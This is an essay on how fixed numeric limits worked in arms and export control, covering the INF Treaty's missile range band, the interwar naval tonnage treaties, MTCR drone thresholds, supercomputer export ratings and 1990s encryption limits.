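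The old numbers still appear in other American rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to export long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to certain countries, but only if the drones could not carry 500 kg for 300 km, according to Mondaq's *BIS Updates Export Controls For Certain UAVs*. Another rule in August relaxed controls on many commercial drones and extended a licence exception to some military ones. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* notes that this exception has the same limit.

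More changes are likely. The State Department finished a 90-day overhaul of its arms export rules on 28 October 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* lists MTCR export policy among the next tasks for U.S. official Thomas DiNanno. The United States has not needed the consent of the 34 other MTCR governments to change how it treats exports that exceed 500 kg and 300 km, though it does need their consent to change those figures.

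## Banning a band of ranges: the INF Treaty

The Missile Technology Control Regime left its members free to build missiles of any range for themselves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 limited that freedom for the United States and the Soviet Union. Both had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and neither could make new ones. The ban covered ballistic and cruise missiles, with nuclear or conventional warheads. Missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal.

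The banned range band reflected a particular fear among some European leaders. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 km. From Soviet territory it could hit most of NATO but not the United States, and these leaders doubted that an American president would risk American cities to retaliate for an attack on Europe. NATO replied in 1979 with a plan to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in western Europe while offering to negotiate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) recounts.

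The upper limit of 5,500 km was the range above which the superpowers already classed missiles as intercontinental. The part of the band below 1,000 km was added late, in 1987, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to scrap these missiles too. If the treaty had left them out, either side could have moved them closer to the front to hit some of the same targets as the longer-range ones.

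### Why zero was easier to check

The treaty nearly set a ceiling instead of a ban. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev proposed removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe but letting the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s in Asia and the United States store 100 missiles at home.

Under that ceiling, a satellite photograph of an SS-20 in Siberia would not have proved a violation, because the missile might have been one of the 33. SS-20s travelled by road, so two photographs from different places might have shown the same missile. A permitted force would also have needed crews, spare parts and test flights, which could have supported a hidden stock. Under a total ban, a single missile anywhere is a violation. The treaty also banned making or flight-testing such missiles (Reagan Library, 1987), so a hidden stock would have become less reliable every year.

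Including conventional missiles also made the treaty easier to verify. If it had banned only nuclear ones, inspectors would have had to find out what was inside each warhead.

By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had destroyed 846. Both could keep the nuclear warheads and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, adapt them for weapons outside the treaty.

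The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bases and let each other's inspectors check the lists and watch the destruction. Each could then carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors could visit only the kinds of site the treaty named, even if another building looked suspicious.

The total ban still left one ambiguity, because the Soviet Union was making a legal intercontinental missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked much like part of an SS-20. American inspectors therefore kept a permanent watch at the gates of the Votkinsk plant, which assembled the SS-25, and Soviet inspectors watched a former missile plant in Utah.

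All these inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. For the remaining 18 years of the treaty, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

### Missiles near the two edges

The Soviet army rated the range of its new missile, the Oka (NATO's SS-23), at 400 km, which put it outside the band. American negotiators thought it could fly 500 km. Gorbachev agreed to give it up, and some of his generals stayed angry about it. The treaty names the Oka among the missiles to destroy, and its rule for measuring range applies only to missiles it doesn't name, so the two sides never had to agree on how far the Oka could fly.

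This worked for missiles that existed in 1987, but not for countries outside the treaty. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have their own Okas, which the treaty did not require them to destroy.

For later ballistic missiles, the treaty defined range as the greatest distance a missile had flown in a test. This is simpler than the MTCR's calculation of what a missile could do. It is also harder to dispute, because a rival can watch a test flight by radar, although the testing country chooses how far the missile flies.

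Russia later built the Iskander and tested its ballistic missile to just under 500 km, the lower limit of the banned range. It also tested another new missile, the RS-26, at ranges below and above 5,500 km, the upper limit.

| RS-26 test | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | about 5,800 km | Failed |
| May 2012 | about 5,800 km | Succeeded |
| October 2012 | 2,050 km | Succeeded |
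| June 2013 | 2,050 km | Succeeded, with a new payload |

The RS-26 apparently counted as an intercontinental missile after one successful flight about 5 per cent beyond the treaty's 5,500 km limit. American senators had foreseen this in 1988, when they asked whether the Soviet Union could develop a missile like the SS-20, test it once above the limit and then test it at shorter ranges. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American negotiators, confirmed that the treaty would not cover such a missile.

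The State Department then qualified his answer, arguing that the treaty might still apply if the long flight used a different configuration from the others, for example one light warhead instead of several. The RS-26 may be such a case, since its first three tests reportedly carried a single warhead and the fourth may have carried several. But it is unclear whether the Soviet Union ever accepted this reading.

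Russia also had an innocent explanation for the shorter flights, which ended at Sary-Shagan, where it tests missile defence radars. It had fired older intercontinental missiles along the same route to study how to get past such defences. The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation. Russia would still have faced limits on the missile despite crossing the INF Treaty's upper range limit, because each RS-26 it deployed would have counted under New START, a separate treaty on long-range nuclear forces.

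Neither side needed missiles with ranges just outside the banned band to threaten targets inside it. The American defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told the Senate in 1988 that the Soviet Union could retarget its intercontinental missiles on Europe. Sea-launched missiles were another substitute. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at Syria from more than 1,500 km away without breaching the treaty. The treaty removed missiles that armies could hide on trucks near a border, but left other ways of hitting the same cities.

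### Two kinds of test

The treaty still allowed ships and aircraft to carry intermediate-range missiles, so it had to let the two countries test them. They could test from land if the launcher was fixed, used only for tests, and distinguishable from the launchers that armies used for ground-launched missiles. This exemption was central to the dispute that ended the treaty.

In 2008 American intelligence noticed that Russia had begun testing a new cruise missile at Kapustin Yar, a test site in the west of the country. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, later explained that officials did not know at first that it was ground-launched. It could have been a naval missile, which Russia was allowed to develop.

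Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, gave the most detailed public account ten years later. He said that Russia had fired the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, because the long flight could have been a test of a naval missile and the short one a test of a ground-launched missile with a permitted range. Together they gave Russia a truck-mounted missile that it knew could fly to prohibited ranges.

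The exemption did not make this legal, because it covered only missiles not meant for use from the ground, and the treaty treated all missiles of one type alike. If both launchers had fired the same missile, the long flights counted against that missile. If Coats was right, the exemption still helped Russia hide the violation, because the Americans had to match two series of tests before they could accuse it.

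The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013, and formally accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. It did not publicly name the missile. Russia denied the charge and complained that it came without details. By December 2016, according to American officials, Russia had begun to deploy the missile. In November 2017 the United States identified it as the 9M729, and Russia admitted that a missile of that name existed.

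Russia described the 9M729 as an improved version of a cruise missile for the Iskander system. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said it had flown to its maximum range, less than 480 km, in September 2017. In January 2019 the Russian military showed the missile's canister to foreign attachés and journalists. It was slightly longer than the older model's, and the officers said the extra space held a larger warhead and guidance system.

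This was weak evidence, since a canister doesn't show how much fuel a missile holds. Even a real flight of 480 km would have proved little. Cruise missiles can turn and fly at different heights, so the treaty measures their range as the greatest distance they could cover before running out of fuel. A tester can make that distance look shorter by ending the flight early.

The American evidence was probably much stronger, but most of it was secret. The United States said it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the designation of the launcher vehicle and the names of the companies involved. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". Two months later all the allies endorsed the charge. They relied partly on American intelligence, but Germany and others badly wanted to keep the treaty, so their agreement is some evidence that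 the charge was true.

In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an obvious interest in making these claims, but if the figure is right, the missile flew at least two and a half times as far as Russia had claimed it could.

### Russia's counter-charges

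Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. The first and weakest charge concerned target missiles used to test missile defences. Some of these targets used engines from old Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 km. The treaty specifically allowed old booster stages for research under certain conditions, and the United States had never put a warhead on these targets.

The second concerned armed drones. The treaty defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up mainly by aerodynamic lift, which also describes a Reaper drone. American officials replied that a drone returns to base after releasing its weapons, while a cruise missile destroys itself. This distinction is sensible, but it isn't in the definition. The negotiators evidently hadn't considered such aircraft, a problem the MTCR's members also had with their limits.

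The third charge was about Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence system that began operating in Romania in 2016. It fires interceptors from a version of the Mk 41, a launcher that American warships also use for Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that, on land, this counted as a launcher for banned missiles. The United States answered that the Romanian version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks, and that nobody had ever fired a ground-launched cruise missile from it.

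The American reading fits the treaty better, because the ban covered launchers according to the missiles they had held or fired. But the difference between the two versions of the launcher was largely invisible from outside. Earlier arms control agreements had required visible differences between similar equipment with different purposes, but the INF Treaty did not require them here. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile more than 500 km from a Mk 41 launcher on a Californian island. The test did not show that the launchers in Romania could do the same, but it made Russia's worry look much less far-fetched.

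According to press reports, Russia offered in Geneva on 15 January 2019 to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned ranges, if the United States demonstrated that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The American negotiators refused, saying that inspecting the missile would not show how far it could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Their point about inspection was technically sound, but a government keener to save the treaty might have used the offer to start talks about better tests.

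### Why the treaty ended

The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

The official reason for the US withdrawal was the 9M729. That is a good reason, since no country wants to be the only one keeping a bargain, but it doesn't explain the timing. The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after accusing Russia of violating it. In early 2017 James Mattis, shortly before he became defence secretary, said that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". In December of that year the Trump administration reaffirmed its support for the treaty, though it also began research on a missile of its own. It announced the withdrawal ten months later.

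When President Trump made that announcement in October 2018, he mentioned China as well as Russia. China had never been a party to the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had joined.

Russia had complained about other countries' missiles much earlier. Its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, raised possible withdrawal with his American counterpart as early as 2005, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. In 2007 he told Robert Gates, by then the American defence secretary, that Russia wanted to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed, with American support, opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, but no other country joined. A country that already had the missiles had little reason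 to give them up when the treaty barred its rivals from having them.

Russia was also concerned about the United States and NATO, perhaps more than about China. In 2007 President Putin also threatened to leave the treaty over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Ten years later, the American general Paul Selva judged that Russia had deployed the 9M729 to threaten NATO.

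Coats dated the start of the 9M729 programme to about the mid-2000s, roughly when Ivanov was sounding out the Americans about leaving the treaty. This timing suggests that Russia wanted the missiles before the alleged violation, and that the violation was partly a result of its fading interest in the treaty. Russia could have withdrawn with six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States to build missiles too, and breaking the treaty in secret delayed that response.

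Neglect of the treaty's commission for settling compliance disputes made things worse. The commission did not meet between 2000 and 2016, and by the time the two sides used it, Russia was about to deploy the missile.

Russia's violation probably mattered most to NATO's European members, who would have found it much harder to support a withdrawal aimed at China. Trump had other reasons to leave the treaty and might have done so without the violation, but Mattis and much of Congress treated Russian cheating as the problem to solve. China's missiles and Russia's dislike of the treaty made both Washington and Moscow less willing to solve it.

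### After the treaty

Russia announced that it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States deployed them there first. NATO dismissed this moratorium because it believed Russia had already deployed one such missile, the 9M729.

In April 2024 the American army took a launcher called Typhon to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. Typhon also took part in an exercise in Japan in September 2025. It carries Tomahawks, which can fly about 1,600 km, in launch cells derived from the Mk 41. The missiles could reach China from either country, so these deployments fit the view that the United States left the treaty because of China better than the view that it left because of Russia.

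Russia used a missile with a range the treaty had banned in November 2024, when it fired an Oreshnik at a missile factory in Dnipro, Ukraine. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its probable range with several warheads at about 3,500 km and reports that this first strike carried 36 inert flechettes, or metal darts. According to the American government, Russia developed the Oreshnik from the RS-26, which officials in Moscow had always insisted was intercontinental. Russian state media, however, describe the Oreshnik as medium-range, as in Sputnik's *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*. With the treaty gone, Moscow no longer had a reason to claim a range above 5,500 km.

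On 4 August 2025, the date doc.surf's *intermediate range nuclear forces treaty* gives for Russia's withdrawal, the Russian foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. It blamed American deployments. Russia had used the Oreshnik in combat nearly nine months earlier, although the moratorium covered deployment rather than use.

Oreshnik launchers reached Belarus in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Belarus hosts nuclear-capable Russian missiles despite talk of US thaw* describes a Russian defence ministry video showing several of them in Belarusian forests. The likely base that Lewis and his colleagues identified is only five kilometres from the Russian border. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje* (2026) points out that moving a missile with this range such a short distance brings no military advantage, so the purpose must be political. It also notes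 that nobody has publicly confirmed how many launchers are there or whether they have complete combat missiles. Ukraine's intelligence chief says units of the brigade that operates the Oreshnik are in Belarus, according to Murdoch's *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (2026).

By September 2026 Russia had fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine three times, and a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee was threatening a fourth strike (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*).

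### What the band contributed

The treaty ended nearly 32 years after it was signed. By the American account, Russia complied for only about the first 20. Even so, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, many of them new, so the limit strongly constrained them at the start.

Banning a band of ranges made agreement easier because it covered the weapons that worried Europe most and left intercontinental missiles to other negotiations, which would probably have taken longer. Scharre and Lamberth count intermediate-range ballistic missiles among the weapons that states have tried to regulate because they could make a crisis more dangerous.

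The treaty's range limits did it surprisingly little damage. The Iskander and the RS-26 gave Russia some of what the treaty was meant to deny it, but the United States did not withdraw over either. If the American account is right, the 9M729's range was well inside the banned band, and moving the limits a few hundred kilometres would not have made it legal. Russia concealed the missile by using the exemption for naval missiles, which existed because the treaty restricted only ground launchers. The United States would not have given up its sea-launched Tomahawks to end that exemption.

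The number of parties also both strengthened and weakened the treaty. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is easier when it needs few countries. Two were enough in 1987, but no longer enough by the 2000s.

A ban on the whole band also gave the parties no way to adjust. Under Gorbachev's Reykjavik proposal, the Soviet Union would have kept a small force of SS-20s in Asia. With that force, Russia might later have felt less need to escape the treaty to counter China. But the Soviet Union could have driven the missiles back towards Europe, so the Americans insisted on eliminating them everywhere.

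## Building up to the limit: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a whole band of missile ranges. In 1922, five naval powers had instead agreed to cap their warships but keep building them, which gave designers a maximum to aim at.

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, they, along with France and Italy, agreed to limit their fleets, and the three largest navies gave up many ships they had or were building. The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers.

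| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| British Empire | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |

The three largest navies therefore stood in a ratio of 5:5:3.

The treaty also limited the size and guns of each ship. A capital ship could weigh up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start a new one for ten years. Any other warship except a carrier could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. A ship above either of these lower limits counted as a capital ship and came under the ten-year halt. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the medium-sized ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade.

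### The maximum becomes the standard

Most cruisers built during the war were far smaller than 10,000 tons. According to Military Wiki's *Heavy cruiser*, the negotiators based the limits on the Hawkins class, unusually large cruisers that Britain already had.

A navy that went on building 6,000-ton cruisers now risked meeting foreign ships of 10,000 tons with heavier guns. Building smaller cruisers also did not free up tonnage for more ships, because the treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage. According to StMU Research Scholars, the treaty's maximum size became the minimum for American cruisers.

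By 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan were ready to limit the number of these ships as well. The London treaty of that year, which is available as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, set these limits for heavy cruisers, meaning those with guns above 6.1 inches:

| Power | Heavy cruisers | Total tonnage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 10,000 |
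| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 9,787 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 9,033 |

More of the cruisers were at the maximum than the averages suggest. The British total is exactly thirteen ships of 10,000 tons and two of 8,400, and the Japanese total is exactly eight of 10,000 and four of 7,100. The two governments officially rated the ships they had built or ordered at these tonnages, so 39 of the 45 permitted heavy cruisers were at the maximum.

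A 10,000-ton cruiser could not carry everything the admirals wanted. Pensacola, the first American cruiser built to the limit, had ten 8-inch guns and could make 32 knots, but its designers had little weight left for armour. *Treaty Cruiser* reports that the men who built such ships called them "tin clads". France's first two treaty cruisers were virtually unprotected, according to Weapons and Warfare.

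American builders even left part of the allowance unused. According to a newspaper report from the time, in Utah Digital Newspapers, they used welding and light metals to save weight, and kept a large safety margin for fear of exceeding 10,000 tons. Pensacola came out at about 9,100 tons. The navy could not use the remaining 900 tons for another heavy cruiser, because the London treaty allowed it only 18. Unlike the superpowers' later limit on nuclear tests, the naval treaties made no exception for slight breaches.

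### What counted as a ton

A limit in tons also needs an agreed way of weighing ships, since a warship gets lighter as it burns fuel (Naval Gazing, 2018). The Washington negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of the ship fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, stores and drinking water, but without fuel or the reserve water for its boilers. Pensacola weighed about 11,500 tons fully loaded, some 2,400 more than its standard displacement.

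The definition suited navies that had to cross oceans. A designer could greatly extend a ship's range while adding few treaty tons, because the definition included the weight of the fuel tanks but not the oil in them.

The United States found another allowance in a clause on rebuilding existing ships, which let a navy add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack. When the Americans turned the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga into carriers, they claimed this on top of the 33,000 tons the treaty allowed for such conversions. They rated each ship at 33,000 tons, although it weighed about 36,000. This was a strained reading, because the clause covered ships a navy was keeping, and the Americans would otherwise have scrapped these two.

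### From battleships to torpedo boats

Competition moved to the ships that the Washington treaty limited less tightly. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, explain that the navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had hardly used their carrier allowances, which encouraged them to build carriers. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards the total. Japan laid down a small carrier, Ryūjō, in 1929. The following year the London negotiators closed this gap by counting carriers of any size.

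Cruisers, destroyers and submarines took longer to limit. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because France and Italy stayed away and Britain, the United States and Japan could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. At London in 1930, those three countries accepted limits on total tonnage for all these types.

Navies then designed ships up to the new limits. The London treaty separated heavy cruisers from light ones by the size of their guns, so a light cruiser could weigh as much as a heavy one. Japan gave each ship of its Mogami class fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States built nine light cruisers of about 10,000 tons. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch ones, which made them heavy cruisers, much as the buyer of a missile advertised at 280 km might fit a lighter warhead to extend its range.

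The London treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan wanted 1,000-ton destroyers to guard its coast, but its destroyer allowance had no room for them. In 1931 its navy decided to build torpedo boats of under 600 tons instead. Each would make 30 knots and carry three 12.7 cm guns and four torpedo tubes, roughly the armament of a small destroyer, on little more than half the weight.

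According to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, the shipyard found after launching the first boat, Chidori, that it was 30 tons too heavy and that its centre of gravity was 30 cm too high. In a trial at 28 knots, it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn. The yard added bulges to the sides, and the navy accepted the boat after further trials.

Tomozuru, the third boat, entered service in February 1934. Before dawn on 12 March it capsized in rough weather while returning from a night exercise near Sasebo. One hundred men died. The boat had a full load of torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have added weight low in the hull.

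The navy then checked the rest of its fleet and found poor stability in Ryūjō, the Mogami class and several classes of destroyer. It rebuilt or redesigned ships throughout 1934 and 1935. Tomozuru returned to service with smaller guns and half as many torpedo tubes. The next class of torpedo boats weighed 840 tons, too much for the exemption. In 1935 a storm tore apart a warship's hull during manoeuvres. Failure Knowledge Database pairs this accident with Tomozuru's.

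The treaty did not oblige anyone to overload a small boat. In his case study of the Tomozuru, Hideo Kobayashi blames the people who demanded so many weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed. But the exemption gave them a strong reason to put those weapons on a small boat, because a safer boat of 1,000 tons would have counted against Japan's total.

### False declarations

Japan's torpedo boats were a legal use of an exemption, however unwise. Other ships were simply heavier than their governments admitted.

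| Ship | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst (Germany) | 26,000 tons | 31,300 tons |
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 tons | 41,700 tons |
| Littorio class (Italy) | 35,000 tons | More than 40,000 tons |

The German figures come from evidence that prosecutors read out at the Nuremberg trial in November 1945. In the transcript, published by PHDN (1945), Bismarck appears under its contract name, "F". The figures seem to come from a file that the archive lists as Harvard Law School's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938). They are strong evidence, since a navy has little reason to exaggerate its own violations in secret papers. The Italian figure, from *The Treaty Battleships*, is less precise.

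Italy was bound by the Washington treaty when it laid down its first two Littorios in 1934, so those ships plainly violated it. Germany had signed neither the Washington nor the London treaty. The Treaty of Versailles restricted its navy until 1935, when Britain agreed to let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. Germany accepted the 35,000-ton limit for individual battleships in a 1937 agreement, a year after it started building Bismarck.

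Scharnhorst's true weight was under 35,000 tons. Germany still gained by understating it, because every ton it hid was another ton it could build within the 35 per cent limit.

Japan was bound by both treaties. It declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons, the figure given in *Unfit for the Sea?* (Papers Past), but the ships weighed considerably more.

No inspectors checked these numbers. Each government told the others a ship's standard displacement, length and width, and how deep it sat in the water. A rival could in principle use these dimensions to catch a lie, because a floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water. A hull of Bismarck's length and width sinks about one metre deeper for every 6,000 tons, so 6,700 undeclared tons should have been visible. But fuel could also add thousands of tons, so a ship that sat deep might be heavier than declared or just have full tanks.

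Weapons and Warfare reports that a British diplomat in Hamburg judged that Bismarck was "drawing a good deal more than she should", but that Britain's political leaders did not want to make trouble over it. Better measurement would not have helped, because the government preferred not to make the accusation.

### A halt or a detour

Historians disagree about what the treaties achieved. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) calls them an instructive example of the mutual benefits of arms control at sea. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) draws on the naval historian John Jordan to argue that the Washington treaty was very effective within its limited aims. It objects to calling the treaty a failure because the Second World War happened, since preventing a war is a lot to expect of an agreement about warships.

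Arms Control Wonk (2012) argues that the 1922 treaty "re-channeled" competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, so the ten-year battleship holiday was a fiction. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* calls the conference "but a truce" in the contest for the Pacific.

At London the powers extended the halt to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy, and the three largest navies agreed to take nine more capital ships out of service. None of the three laid down a battleship between the end of 1922 and 1 January 1937, when Britain started two on the first day it was free to. This is good evidence that the limit was binding, so "fiction" is too strong.

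The treaties redirected only part of the American shipbuilding effort from battleships to cruisers. Arms Control Wonk puts the capital ships that the United States gave up at 771,000 tons. The country built 27 cruisers under the two treaties, which at 10,000 tons each would come to 270,000 tons, or about a third as much. Some of the battleships were old and due for scrapping anyway, and tonnage is only a rough guide to cost, but the United States still appears to have saved much more on battleships than it spent on cruisers.

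### How the limits ended

The Washington treaty was to last until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless one of the five governments gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan had long resented being allowed only three-fifths of the American tonnage, and it gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. It then walked out of the conference that was meant to replace both treaties. The Yamato battleships it began in 1937 were far above the 35,000-ton limit, which no longer applied to Japan.

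Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936. It dropped the limits on total tonnage, kept the limit of 35,000 tons for a battleship and cut the limit on its guns from 16 inches to 14. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if Japan or Italy, the other Washington powers, did not join. Another clause allowed the parties to raise the tonnage limit if a country outside the treaty exceeded it. These clauses protected the parties from rivals that exceeded the limits, but only if the parties could change their designs in time.

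The United States invoked the clause on guns in July 1937, early enough to give its new North Carolina class 16-inch guns. Britain had started the King George V class six months earlier and could no longer change the design, so those ships went to war with 14-inch guns. Hitler renounced the naval agreement with Britain in the spring of 1939. Britain's new battleships had kept to the limits and, according to Weapons and Warfare, were individually inferior to Bismarck.

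## Fixed numbers and advancing technology

The naval powers could keep the 35,000-ton limit on battleships unchanged for fourteen years because shipbuilding changed fairly slowly. Computers improve much faster. A speed that only a weapons laboratory can afford in one decade may be available in a games console in the next, so an export limit fixed at that speed ends up restricting consoles. Progress can affect a fixed number in other ways too. It made the weak encryption that American companies were allowed to sell abroad nearly worthless, and it turned a limit on growing human embryos from a formality into a real obstacle.

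### Supercomputers

In the 1990s the United States rated computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from a machine's design. Exporters needed a licence to send computers above a set rating to some destinations. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy without a licence, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost no fast computers. Most of the argument was about the third tier, around 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

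| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two figures are general definitions of a high-performance computer, and the rest are the limits for civilian buyers in the third tier. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace most of these changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year.

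Ordinary products kept catching up with the threshold anyway. In June 1999, American officials were studying whether they could restrict foreign sales of a chip in Sony's PlayStation II, according to Gosselin's *Trade Controls on Computers No Easy Goal* (1999). That September, Steve Jobs said the government classed Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer and barred its export to more than 50 countries (HPCwire, *Apple Tries to Get G4 Export Ban Lifted*, 1999). By 2004, most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 definition.

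The government based new thresholds largely on what the industry was about to sell, because it thought it could no longer control those computers. The thresholds were only loosely connected to the military uses it had reason to fear. In August 2000 manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so the president set the limit at 28,000. A 1998 law also required him to tell Congress about every military use for the computers he was releasing from control. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that a study for the government had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report covered only 22.

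Even the market forecasts could be wrong. A computer industry group had suggested raising the limit, and the government justified the new limit of 190,000 by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. When auditors contacted the companies for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server.

The threshold also applied to one machine at a time, but buyers could link ordinary machines together. By 1999 people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set in 2000. The Arms Control Association put a Pentium III desktop of the time at about 1,300 MTOPS. Added together, 54 of them would reach 70,000, although linked machines lose some speed when they exchange data.

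A cluster was not a perfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not match stand-alone machines, and GAO noted that countries of concern had struggled to build computers in the newly released range. The State Department disagreed and thought clusters had made effective control impossible. The auditors had called the whole system "ineffective" in 2000, which goes a little too far, because it could still keep a buyer from getting a convenient machine, even if it could not keep them from getting the computing power.

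The unit itself was failing as well. MTOPS depended mostly on how fast a processor's clock ticked and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. By 1997 officials and industry experts had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, agreed on a replacement, and the United States adopted it the following April. The new measure counts only calculations on long, precise numbers of the kind that scientific simulations use, and multiplies the total by a weight:

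adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of such calculations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The American government considered vector machines much more valuable for military work. With the threshold at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, while a cluster of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion before needing one.

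The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the threshold took account of clusters China already had, and calls the weight of 0.3 a "rough approximation". The new formula was easier to calculate than MTOPS and separated special machines from ordinary ones more accurately, but it still needed updating. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes a later American rule that raised the threshold after another Wassenaar agreement in December 2009.

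### Encryption

American export rules in the 1990s also limited the strength of encryption. According to *FREAK TLS attack*, the usual limits were 40 bits for a key that both sides share and 512 bits for RSA, a method that lets a browser send a secret to a server it has never dealt with before. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. An RSA key has to be much longer because an attacker can break it by splitting one very large number into its two prime factors, which is easier than trying every possible key.

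The limit was meant to let the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the American government, read foreign messages while keeping them safe from everyone else. This depended on the agency having far more computing power than anyone else, and the gap closed quickly. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key protecting a Netscape web session in about eight days, using idle time on more than 100 computers. In January 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

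When a limit on computer performance falls behind the market, manufacturers demand a higher one. American software companies complained about the old encryption limit for the same reason, since foreign rivals could sell stronger products. But that limit also left customers who had bought the permitted software less protected every year.

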